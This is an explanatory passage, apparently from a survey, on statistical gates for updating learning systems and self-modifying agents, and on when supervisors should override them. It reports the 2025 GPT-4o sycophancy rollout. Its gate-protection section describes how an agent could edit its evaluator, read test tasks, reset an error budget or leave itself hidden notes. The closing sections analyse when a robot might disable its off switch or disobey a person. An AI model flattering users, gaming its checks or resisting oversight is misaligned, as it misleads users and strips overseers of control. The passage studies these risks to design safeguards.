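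Known structure can also reduce the amount of data needed. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) relies on engineers to specify which actions share the same unknown probabilities. If every icy square is equally slippery, for example, a slip on one is evidence about all the others. In some tests, this cut the data needed by more than a factor of 100. But an unlucky sample then distorts the estimates for every icy square, and the worst results were worse than with ordinary SPIBB. Those losses were within the guarantee, but that isn't reassuring, because in one task the guarantee allowed a loss of about 2,895.

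Neither approach handles camera images, which have no short list of states to count. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, instead keep each new policy close to the last one. They limit how far the probability of any action can change, and use a learned model to predict the results. The closeness matters because the model is reliable only in situations the current policy often meets. They prove that

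real improvement ≥ improvement predicted by the model − ζ,

where ζ here depends on the model's error. The proof requires that no action's probability grows by a factor of 1/γ or more. With γ = 0.99, a probability of 50% could rise only to about 50.5% in one update. The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, discourages larger changes but doesn't forbid them.

Delgrange and colleagues tested DeepSPI on 57 Atari games played from screen images, and it scored higher overall than PPO, a widely used algorithm that also limits the size of updates. These games have far more states than a 25-state grid. But DeepSPI applies each update during learning without first testing it on separate data. The high scores show that it learns well, but they are weak evidence that any particular update was safe.

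### Trying new actions on a budget

When the records contain too little about a new action, someone has to try it. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, give the example of a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. In a *bandit* problem, the learner repeatedly chooses from a list of options and sees the reward only for the one it chose. The *conservative* version adds a rule that must hold after every round t:

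total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × t × μ₀,

where μ₀ is the average reward of the incumbent option and α is the share that the company is willing to lose.

The rule lets the robot build up a surplus of reward and use it to try new routes. Suppose its usual route earns 0.5 per trip and α is 10%, so the rule requires an average of 0.45 per trip. Each usual trip adds 0.05 to the surplus. A new route might earn nothing, which would reduce the surplus by 0.45, so the robot can try it after nine usual trips. Once it has enough evidence that the new route earns at least 0.45 per trip, it can take that route any number of times, because further trips no longer reduce the surplus.

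Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, first picks the option that could plausibly be best. It then pessimistically estimates what the savings would be after trying that option, and uses the incumbent instead if the estimate is below zero. A simpler approach is to save enough at the start to cover all later exploration, but in the worst case this multiplies the reward lost while learning by about 1/(αμ₀), or 20 in the example. Conservative UCB adds only a fixed amount to the lost reward.

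The test can still be too cautious. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) found that a related algorithm often uses the old policy for a very long time before it explores. The delay came mainly from pessimistic estimates, not the rule itself. A version that followed the same rule but knew the true rewards explored almost as freely as an unrestricted learner.

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) tests algorithms that learn only from which of two options a user prefers. In runs of 10,000 rounds, its conservative algorithms never broke the rule, while the unrestricted ones broke it in most or all settings. One of the conservative algorithms matched or beat its unrestricted counterpart when the permitted loss, α, was 5% or more. Caution reduced performance most when α was small and there were many options.

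A limit on the total can allow a long run of bad trips. After 1,000 usual trips, the robot has saved 50, enough for 111 trips in a row that earn nothing. Customers on those trips might object even if the company doesn't. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which requires every choice to earn at least the chosen share of the incumbent's reward, so the learner can't use savings from earlier rounds to make up for a bad one.

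The savings are less dependable when the agent's actions change its situation. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that returning to the incumbent may not rebuild them straight away. If the robot explores the far side of the river and runs its battery low, the incumbent has to start there with a low battery, and may earn less than it would have on its usual round. Their algorithm accounts for this when deciding whether a new policy is safe to try.

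### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, with a new version that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

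The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, OpenAI compared the candidate with the existing model in several ways:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
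| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

The expert testers had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good test results. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

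The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored usage, internal signals and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI doesn't mention any preset threshold for a rollback in its account. Staff judged the behaviour unacceptable, and they could act within days because they still had a working previous version.

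More data of the same kind would probably not have stopped the launch. The A/B test measured ratings, preferences and usage, and people often like being agreed with. A larger test would have narrowed the uncertainty about whether users liked the new version, which would have made the case for launching it look stronger. A confidence bound would not have helped either, because it accounts for sampling error, not for measuring the wrong thing. The training had also rewarded thumbs-up ratings, so the test partly measured what the update had learned to produce. OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

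The gate's expert testers could detect the problem, but their doubts couldn't block the launch. OpenAI's formal safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and will block launches over concerns about behaviour even when A/B tests look good. The new tests address a known fault. Giving weight to testers' unease could also catch faults that nobody has thought to measure, though it would hold back some harmless updates.

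## Agents that rewrite their own instructions or code

The tests in the previous section evaluate one update, but some agents built on language models propose dozens of updates to themselves. Usually the model stays fixed and the agent edits its *harness*, the prompts, code and tools around the model that determine how the agent approaches a task. For example, an agent that keeps failing to log in to a website might write itself a rule to check for a second password prompt, and follow it in every later task.

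A gate that is reliable for one update can be unreliable over many. If a useless update has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 useless updates passes is about 64%, and for 100 it is more than 99%.

Small permitted losses also add up. A gate that allows a drop of one percentage point per update, so that noise doesn't cause it to reject good updates, could work as designed and still allow a drop of 20 points over 20 updates.

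Changes can also interact. One rule might require a customer-service agent to confirm every refund with the customer, and another might require it to end conversations after two messages. Each could be an improvement alone, but together they would leave refunds unfinished. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) argues that safety analysis should track each lasting change separately, because a single update can alter several parts of the harness.

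### Gradual deterioration in medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration has traditionally approved medical software in a locked form and reviewed each later change separately. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers agree on an update procedure in advance and then follow it without further review. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied what such a procedure should require. They were concerned about *bio-creep*, a term from drug trials for the gradual decline that can occur when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last. After ten such approvals, the newest drug may be much worse than the first.

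Under their definition, an update is acceptable if no measure of accuracy falls by more than a set margin and at least one measure improves. One of their examples, ContaCT, looks for blocked blood vessels in brain scans. It detected 87% of blockages and correctly cleared 89% of the scans without one. With a margin of 2 percentage points, an acceptable update could lower the detection rate by 1.9 points and raise the rate of correct clearance by 0.1. Ten such updates would reduce detection to 68% and raise correct clearance only to 90%.

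This can happen under a policy called Reset, which compares each candidate with the version now in use. Another policy, Baseline, compares it with the version first approved. That limits the total decline, but the software can lose any improvement made since. If detection had risen to 95%, Baseline could still allow a candidate that detected 86%, provided it cleared slightly more healthy scans than the original.

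In simulations, accuracy regularly deteriorated under policies that didn't control errors over the whole run. Feng and colleagues also designed policies that limit the expected number or proportion of bad approvals. These controlled the deterioration and still approved nearly as many useful updates. However, the patients and the source of data never changed in the simulations. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that such error limits hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout.

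### A fixed budget for false adoptions

A *Gödel machine*, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003, rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worth making. Such proofs are very hard to find for systems that learn. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, which they revised in 2026, replace the proof with a statistical test. All the tests in a run share one error budget, and each attempt has five steps:

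1. The agent proposes changes and may try them on development tasks.
2. The system selects one candidate and freezes it, together with the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test.
3. The system reserves part of the error budget before it collects any results.
4. Both versions attempt the same freshly drawn tasks, and the candidate replaces the incumbent only if it passes the test.
5. The system records the result and the budget spent, even if the attempt failed, and continues from whichever version is now in force.

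Write δ for the whole budget, such as 5%, and α_k for the part reserved for attempt k. A *false adoption* is the adoption of a candidate that is no better than the incumbent. A valid test limits the probability of this to α_k, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, so

P(any false adoption) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …

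This *union bound* doesn't require the attempts to be independent. That matters here because each adoption changes what the agent proposes next. The amounts must also never add up to more than δ, however long the run. One suitable choice is

α_k = δ/[k(k + 1)] = δ[1/k − 1/(k + 1)].

When the terms are added, the second part of each cancels the first part of the next, so the first K attempts use a total of δ[1 − 1/(K + 1)], which is always less than δ. With a budget of 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every change the agent ever adopts is a real improvement on the chosen measure.

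Because α_k shrinks, later candidates need stronger evidence. For task scores between 0 and 1, a simple test adopts the candidate if its average lead over n paired tasks is more than √(2 ln(1/α)/n). If the true lead is μ, the following number of pairs is enough to accept the candidate with probability 1 − β:

n = (2/μ²)(√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

With a true lead of 0.05, a 90% chance of acceptance takes about 9,460 paired tests on the first attempt, 14,730 on the tenth and 20,100 on the hundredth. The size of the lead matters more than the number of attempts, because halving it quadruples the number of pairs needed. More efficient tests need fewer pairs.

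### What the budget prevents and what it misses

Wu and colleagues compared gates on a program that estimates integrals. The agent adjusted one setting, and the score was the share of 36 problems that the program solved accurately enough. Screening alone adopted any candidate that did better on eight paired tests. The other two gates gave candidates that passed this screen a fuller test, either at a fixed 5% level or with the shrinking budget. Over 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each, the results were:

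| Policy | Runs with a false adoption | Final score | Paired tests per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening alone | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Fixed 5% level | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Shrinking budget | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Refuse every change | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

The shared budget prevented false adoptions but used about 8.9 times the resources of screening. The fixed level did just as well with fewer resources than the budget. When solutions had to be ten times as accurate, screening alone also made no false adoptions, and all three gates reached the same score. The experiment is therefore evidence for a fuller test, but not for a shared budget.

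The budget did reduce false adoptions in a second simulation, in which the researchers set the true effect of each change. A false adoption occurred in 3.95% of runs with the fixed level and 0.15% with the budget. Almost all the false adoptions the budget prevented were of changes that had no effect, so it avoided very little harm.

The budget also led to missed useful updates. When the best changes raised the score by 0.25, runs with the budget adopted an average of 5.03 useful updates, compared with 5.36 for runs with the fixed level. When the best changes raised it by only 0.10, the averages were 0.32 with the budget and 1.30 with the fixed level, out of nearly 18 useful proposals. The budget was only partly responsible, because the test was also poor at detecting small gains and could use at most 512 pairs.

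Wu and colleagues also tried the gate on an image classifier. The first candidate beat the incumbent by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 paired draws and replaced it. The second had gained 0.43 points on the development images but was 0.016 points behind in the new test, so the gate kept the incumbent. These two attempts show that the procedure can run on a real learning system, but they are too few to estimate how often it makes mistakes.

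Such a budget can eventually stop improvement. Wu and colleagues prove that in settings like their second simulation, where each test has a fixed maximum size, the agent will adopt only a finite number of changes, even if it keeps proposing good ones. Larger tests may avoid this limit. Starting a new budget would allow more changes, but the original guarantee would no longer cover the whole run.

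### Fixing one failure and causing another

An agent usually rewrites its instructions because something went wrong. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the gate that approves the change must check tasks that used to succeed as well as the failure that prompted it. Suppose an agent fails 20% of its tasks. If a change fixes a quarter of those failures but breaks a tenth of the tasks the agent used to complete, its success rate gains 5 percentage points and loses 8.

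The basic gate lets scores on previously successful tasks change by up to a set average amount, and counts all of that change as a possible loss. Above a certain success rate, it therefore can't approve any update, even a harmless one. If the permitted change is 0.05 and the agent already succeeds on 96% of tasks, for example, the possible loss is 4.8 percentage points, while fixing every remaining failure would gain only 4. Cai and colleagues show that a gate can still approve updates above that rate if it measures each candidate's actual losses.

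Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, tested a gate that checks both kinds of task. When an agent stops making progress or gets worse, it can examine the record and write itself a new rule. The gate replays up to three sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two *protected cases*, which are past sessions that went well on at least one measure. It adopts the rule if both of these conditions hold:

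- The measure that the rule is meant to improve rises by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, in at least one failure case.
- No measure falls by 0.05 or more in any replayed case.

When a session can't be replayed, the gate monitors the next three sessions and keeps the rule if the failure stops or becomes sufficiently less frequent. This check has no protected cases, so it can't detect damage to other behaviour. The rule is also in force during the trial, so a bad rule can do harm before the gate removes it.

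The researchers ran four language models on four sets of tasks, with and without the self-healing system. The agents proposed 2,306 rules. The gate adopted 1,244 and refused 1,062, basing 383 of the refusals on replay. In 172 of these, the rule hadn't fixed the failure. In the other 211, it had fixed the failure but damaged protected behaviour, so a gate that checked only the original failure would have accepted the rule.

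Those 211 rules made up 55% of the rules refused by replay, but only about a quarter of all the rules decided by replay. The true proportion of damaging rules may be higher, because two protected cases can reveal little of the damage. It may also be lower, because an agent's results vary between attempts and the researchers didn't measure how often a second replay would give the same verdict.

Agents with the system scored higher on task completion in all 16 comparisons, but the difference was statistically clear in only two. In the largest comparison, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. The system cost 1.72 times as much as the ordinary agents, and tasks took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long.

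These comparisons can't show whether the gate itself helped, because the ordinary agents had neither the gate nor the rules. Tayebati and colleagues designed but didn't run a comparison with agents that adopt each rule as soon as they write it. They also warn that such agents might not have adopted the same 211 damaging rules, since each adopted rule affects which failures come next and which rules the agent then writes.

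### When every rule passes but the agent gets worse

One of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna, performed worse as it accumulated rules on AppWorld, a collection of tasks that involve using apps. In the first quarter of the run, it had an average of 13 rules and scored 0.017 higher than the same model without the system. By the last quarter, it had 70 rules and scored 0.016 lower, even though every rule had passed the gate.

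Tayebati and colleagues could not tell whether the rules contradicted one another or there were too many for the model to use well. The text the model processed per turn grew from 1.5 to 2.5 times the normal amount. Among the four other runs with comparable records, only one declined, and its number of rules stayed constant, so a growing collection doesn't always cause harm.

The system's second check for such problems replayed every stored case under all the current rules to detect a drop of 0.05 or more on any measure. But the stored cases were all sessions in which something had gone wrong, and the decline was small and spread across many tasks. Replay may also fail to reproduce how the agent searches a large collection of rules during live work.

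A random sample of ordinary tasks would be a better check, but detecting small declines takes many tests. By the formula above, about 82,000 paired tests would be enough to detect a difference of 0.016 with 90% probability at the 5% significance level. An easier precaution would be to limit the number of rules, although the agent might then have to delete useful ones.

### Tests that allow repeated looks

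A test with a fixed sample size is valid only if the system checks the result once. If the system checks after every task and stops as soon as the candidate is ahead, it is more likely to adopt a candidate that isn't an improvement. An *anytime-valid* test remains valid however often the system checks.

Wu and colleagues describe an adoption rule that works like a series of bets. The system starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets a fifth of its money on the candidate in each paired test. A clear win multiplies the money by 1.2, and a clear loss multiplies it by 0.8. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance of ever reaching 40 units is at most 1 in 40. The system can therefore adopt the candidate as soon as it has 40 units, for example after 21 clear wins in a row, with a false-adoption risk of at most 2.5%.

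Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, uses tests of this kind to control changes to a harness, with an error budget based on the Statistical Gödel Machine. Sengupta also addresses the problem that a self-modifying agent can influence the tasks it meets, the data it learns from and even the tests it takes, while most guarantees assume that these are independent of the agent. If they aren't, the guarantees no longer apply, although the agent may still improve.

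Sengupta's gate is meant to allow for this by subtracting an estimate of how much the change shifts the results. The correction requires a known limit on the agent's influence, and Sengupta does not prove that the whole loop is safe. The gate also accepts a change if the corrected lower bound on its benefit is no worse than a small permitted loss. Unless engineers set that loss to zero, repeated updates could cause the kind of decline that Feng and colleagues studied.

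The gate may also reject changes indefinitely. Sengupta left it out of the live coding tests because it took too long, so the improvements in those tests are not evidence that the gate works.

### Refusing risky updates to a personal assistant

*Safe Personal RSI* (November 2026) tests a simpler gate on Kicker, a personal health assistant. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, which here means only changes to the assistant's prompts. The gate compares risk and usefulness before and after a change, and keeps the current prompts if no new version passes.

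The researchers gave three language models two deliberately risky edits. One encouraged the assistant to accept reasonable offers on its owner's behalf. The other pressed it to clear the inbox, share details on request and stop asking questions. The gate refused 20 of 21 attempts, 12 on grounds of risk and eight on grounds of usefulness. Without the gate, violations on Qwen3-14B, the most vulnerable model, would have risen from 21 in 140 simulated attacks to 39 with the first edit or 55 with the second.

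The 20 refusals are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same two edits were submitted up to four times for each model. On GPT-5.6 Sol, the edits caused at most one violation in 140 attacks, but the gate refused all eight attempts, seven of them for lack of usefulness. Refusing edits that bring no benefit is sensible, but it doesn't show that the gate can recognise dangerous ones.

The system was less successful at repairing bad edits. All 20 repairs that used standard safety clauses failed. In a separate experiment, a language model rewrote the second edit for GPT-5.6 Luna, and violations fell from nine in 84 attacks to none. A handwritten rule about the owner's authority did equally well.

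The gate in *Safe Personal RSI* requires at least five test runs of each version but doesn't account for chance variation in the results, so it offers no statistical guarantee. It also has no error budget, so a bad edit gets another chance to pass by luck each time it is resubmitted.

### A limit on what the agent can become

The gates described so far assess each change by its results. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, argue that engineers must also limit the range of models an agent could turn itself into.

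*Capacity* measures the range of models available to an agent. For yes-or-no predictions, it is the largest number of examples that those models could fit whatever the answers were. With one input, for example, polynomials of degree d can fit any answers to some set of d + 1 examples. An agent that can keep raising the degree can eventually fit all its data perfectly, including any errors in the data, so a good fit no longer shows that it has learned anything.

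Wang and colleagues prove that an agent can be guaranteed to learn from a limited amount of data, whatever the data's distribution, if and only if the capacity of everything it could become has a fixed limit. An agent without such a limit may still learn some tasks well, but no guarantee can cover every task.

Their gate therefore accepts a change only if it clearly improves performance on validation data and stays within a cap on capacity. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least a chosen amount, τ, which limits the number of changes. If the error starts at 30%, the best achievable error is 10% and τ is 2 percentage points, the agent can make at most ten changes.

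The cap also lets the agent reuse the same validation data for every change, because the guarantee covers all the permitted models from the start. The Statistical Gödel Machine needs a fresh sample for each change but no cap. Working without a cap is a considerable advantage for agents that write their own code, since it is hard to see how engineers could calculate a useful cap on everything such an agent might write.

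### Keeping the gate out of the agent's reach

All these guarantees assume that the agent can't alter the gate. An agent that can edit the evaluator can raise its score without doing anything better. If it can read the test tasks, it can write the answers into its instructions.

The budget needs protection too. Suppose a restart resets the attempt counter after every ten attempts. Each set of ten then adds about 4.5 percentage points to the limit on the chance of a false adoption, so after 20 sets the limit is 91% instead of 5%, even though each test would still look correct. Wu and colleagues therefore keep the evaluator, the access to test data, the test and the budget record in a layer that no candidate can rewrite.

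Wang and colleagues point out that letting the agent edit its gate leads to a regress. A second gate would have to approve those edits, and something would have to protect the second gate. They suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every edit to preserve the cap on capacity, but they don't claim to have solved the problem.

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) applies the same principle. The agent can edit only its harness, not the isolated environments where the tests run, the limits on network access or the scan for attempts to cheat. The agent could remove any safety restriction written into the harness, so the paper recommends keeping safeguards outside it and reviewing the new code before use.

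Protecting the files may not be enough if the agent tries to get round the gate. In the self-healing system, the agent can't edit the evaluator, the stored cases or the record of adopted rules. But Tayebati and colleagues assume it won't try to manipulate the evaluator or save instructions somewhere the gate doesn't check. An agent that left itself notes in an ordinary work file could change its later behaviour without submitting a rule.

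A protected evaluator can still be wrong, and an agent may find the fault before its engineers do. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) therefore allows changes to the evaluator, but only when its results differ from real-world results. Changes to the agent's guidance follow different rules. Both kinds of change are limited to an approved list of components, which can rule out useful changes. Wu and colleagues require a separate justification for any change to the evaluator, because a candidate's success under the old scoring rule is no evidence that the new rule is better.

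## Weighing unnecessary overrides against missed ones

Update gates reject some good changes to stop bad ones, and supervisors likewise override some harmless actions to stop dangerous ones. The acceptable number of unnecessary overrides depends on how serious each kind of error is and how common real danger is.

### When an override is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the agent's proposed action causes an accident, and H the size of the harm. The fallback may cause an equally bad accident, with probability q. Overriding also has a cost c, such as a delay, whether or not there was any danger. On average, allowing the action costs pH and overriding it costs qH + c. The supervisor should therefore override when pH is greater than qH + c, which is the same as

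p > q + c/H.

Suppose a delivery robot's supervisor can order an emergency stop. An injury counts as 10,000, the delays and damaged parcels from a stop count as 50, and there is a 0.1% chance that a cyclist behind runs into the stopped robot and gets hurt. The supervisor should stop the robot when the chance that its next action injures someone exceeds 0.001 + 50/10,000 = 0.006, or 0.6%. An action with a 99% chance of being harmless still has a 1% chance of causing an injury, so the supervisor should stop it. Most such stops will turn out to be unnecessary, although each was the right decision at the time.

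The probability p should include only harm that a later override could not prevent. If the robot is 50 metres from a wall and needs 10 metres to stop, one more step towards the wall adds almost no risk, because the supervisor can still stop it afterwards.

### Why most alarms can be false

Engineers rarely know p directly. They usually have an alarm with known error rates, and to estimate p from it they also need to know how common hazards are. Suppose one step in 10,000 is hazardous, meaning that the proposed action would cause an accident. The alarm detects 99% of hazards but also sounds on 1% of safe steps. In a million steps, it sounds on 99 of the 100 hazardous steps and 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are real.

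After an alarm, p is therefore about 0.0098. If a stop costs 50, p exceeds the threshold of 0.006, so the supervisor should override even though 99% of alarms are false. If a stop costs 200, the threshold rises to 0.021 and overriding is a mistake. At that cost, stopping at every alarm over the million steps would cost about 2.1 million, compared with 1 million without a supervisor.

A better alarm can justify more expensive overrides, but it matters which error rate the engineers improve:

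| Hazards detected | False alarms on safe steps | Alarms that are real | Highest override cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.98% | 88 |
| 99.9% | 1% | 0.99% | 89 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 9.0% | 891 |

Nearly all the alarms come from safe steps, so cutting false alarms to a tenth makes each alarm about nine times as likely to be real, while cutting missed hazards to a tenth hardly changes that likelihood. The same arithmetic applies to monitors for language-model agents, whose false-alarm rates the next section covers.

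### What the rule leaves out

The rule represents harm with a single number, H, which is hard to set when the harm can't be undone. As H grows, c/H shrinks towards zero and the rule becomes p > q. If no benefit could make up for the harm, the supervisor should choose whichever option is less likely to cause it. The quality of the fallback then matters more than the loss from using it. But p and q are both estimates, and a tiny difference between them could keep the agent from ever doing its job.

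A temporary override is most useful when it can be undone but the harm it prevents would be permanent. Suppose the robot is about to cross a frozen canal, and there is a 0.5% chance that the ice breaks and the robot is lost, at a cost of 10,000. Forbidding the crossing means a detour that costs 100, which is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the robot is above 1%. If that were the only alternative, the supervisor should let the robot cross. But holding the robot back while someone tests the ice costs only 10, which lowers the threshold to about 0.1%, so the supervisor should make it wait. If the canal were ankle-deep and someone could lift the robot out for 50, the threshold for waiting would be about 20%, and the robot could go straight ahead.

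The engineers may also not know the probabilities. Suppose they know only that p is between 0.001 and 0.02. At worst, a needless stop wastes 50, while a missed stop loses 140 more than stopping would have. An engineer who wants to limit the worst mistake would stop the robot. However, if the risk of stopping could also be as high as 0.02, a bad stop could waste 240, and the same engineer would let the robot continue.

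Repeated overrides can do more harm together than the sum of their separate harms. In the example with a stop cost of 50, the supervisor reduces losses over a million steps from 1 million to about 616,000. But suppose each false alarm has a one-in-1,000 chance of annoying the operator enough to switch the supervisor off for good. With one false alarm every 100 steps, the supervisor would last about 100,000 steps on average and provide only about a tenth of that reduction.

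An override also prevents the agent from learning what would have happened. If that information is worth v, the threshold becomes q + (c + v)/H. With v = 100 and c = 50, the threshold rises from 0.006 to 0.016, and the alarm no longer justifies a stop. This is a weak argument for experimenting near pedestrians, because they bear the risk while the robot's owner gets most of the benefit. A simulator or a closed track may provide the same information without endangering them.

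### Auto GCAS and the last possible moment

Auto GCAS, the F-16 recovery system from the first section, faces all of these problems except the last, since it doesn't learn. It is meant to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground, usually because the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. Edwards Air Force Base, where the US Air Force tested the system, reports that 34 such F-16 accidents killed 24 people between 1992 and 2004.

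Earlier systems only warned the pilot, which doesn't help a pilot who has passed out. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) reported that because so many of the warnings were false, pilots quickly learned to ignore them or turned the systems off.

The designers of Auto GCAS gave it three requirements, in this order:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere with the pilot.
3. Prevent collisions.

*The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, by the FAA VAIL Project, which is building open-source versions, explains why the system ranks preventing collisions below avoiding harm and avoiding interference with the pilot. If the system can't verify which way up the aircraft is, a recovery might fly it into the ground, so the system does nothing. If it interferes too often, pilots will switch it off, as they did with warning systems. Needless recoveries can also distract or disorient them.

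In the decision rule, the first requirement keeps q low and the second limits the harm from needless overrides. Under the detailed requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list, Auto GCAS must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery, turn the system off, or choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying. This ranking of requirements is stricter than the decision rule, which would allow a risky recovery if a crash were otherwise certain. An unconscious pilot therefore gets no help if a sensor has failed. But a supervisor that acts on bad data can cause a crash, as happened with Boeing's 737 MAX (covered in a later section).

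Auto GCAS delays its recovery to avoid interfering. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now and compares that path with a profile of the terrain ahead. It starts the recovery when the predicted path touches the profile, which includes a safety margin.

The engineers used a 1995 study to decide how late a recovery should begin. Pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds, started an aggressive recovery when they felt they had to, and then rated the timing and their own anxiety. From the results, the engineers defined a recovery as free of nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still work, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then.

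Waiting also solves much of the base-rate problem. Fighter pilots often dive on purpose, so a steep dive high above the ground is weak evidence that anything is wrong, but a pilot's failure to pull up with 1.5 seconds left is strong evidence. The delay makes false alarms much rarer and still gives the aircraft time to recover, but it leaves little room for errors in the terrain map or the predicted path.

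### The rescue in May 2016

Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* gives the student's account of the rescue over Arizona. The student, call sign Ocho, usually got tunnel vision before blacking out, but on 5 May he had no warning. As his F-16 fell, his instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, radioed him three times to recover, at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. Cockpit warnings also sounded. Auto GCAS took over around the time of the third call, at 8,760 feet and 652 knots according to Fighter Sweep.

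Ocho woke to hear O'Sullivan shouting, was confused for about a second, and started to pull up. By then the aircraft was already rolling upright. He might conceivably have saved himself, but at the speed the aircraft was falling, the same recovery would have failed if it had started about three seconds later.

In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Israel is about to install the system on its F-16s. The count may be out of date, because Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page gives the same figures and still describes installations planned for 2019 and 2020 as upcoming.

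There is no matching public count of failures. The FAA VAIL Project has claimed that no F-16 has flown into the ground in this way since the Air Force installed the system, but it cites no accident records. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, but that figure describes its capability, not its results. Thuloweit mentions that test pilots were working on fixes for problems found in service, so the system has had some faults. The rescues are good evidence that it saves lives, but nobody can calculate its error rates without a count of missed crashes and needless recoveries.

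### Why an agent might let itself be overruled

Auto GCAS can overrule the pilot, but a conscious pilot can interrupt its recovery maneuver. This makes sense partly because an unconscious pilot can't interrupt, so an interruption is evidence that someone is in control. The evidence is imperfect, since a disoriented pilot can interrupt a recovery that is needed.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a similar exchange between a person and a robot that could disable its own off switch. The robot is trying to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is. It has three options: act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth zero. A perfectly rational person allows the action only when U is positive. If E means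 the average over the robot's beliefs, the value of waiting is

E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than max(E[U], 0).

If the robot doesn't wait for the person's decision, it can either act at once or switch itself off, whichever is better. Suppose it believes there is an 80% chance that its action is worth 10 and a 20% chance that it does 20 of damage. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 8, because the person blocks the action when it would do damage. The robot therefore gains by leaving the off switch alone, even if it cares only about the result for the person.

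This argument weakens if the person makes mistakes. If they choose wrongly a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, so the robot should wait only if e is below a third. If the robot learns more and becomes 98% sure that the action is good, it should wait only if the person is wrong less than about 4% of the time. An adaptive agent may therefore become less willing to accept an override as it learns, which is an improvement if its confidence is justified but dangerous otherwise.

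Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. They also warn against making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, because that makes it less useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human errors.

The original game also assumes that delay doesn't reduce the payoff. In the example with a perfectly rational person, the robot gains 4 by waiting, so it would act at once if the delay reduced the payoff by 5. A robot that makes ten decisions a second can't ask about each one. The game has only one round, and the person is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then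 decide for itself. The result is a reason to build agents that are uncertain about their goals, but it doesn't guarantee that such an agent will always accept an override.

### What it costs to obey a fallible person

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that receives an order from a person in every round and may disobey it. The robot learns the person's preferences from these orders. If the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model of the person is correct, the best robot sometimes disobeys, and does better on average than one that always obeys.

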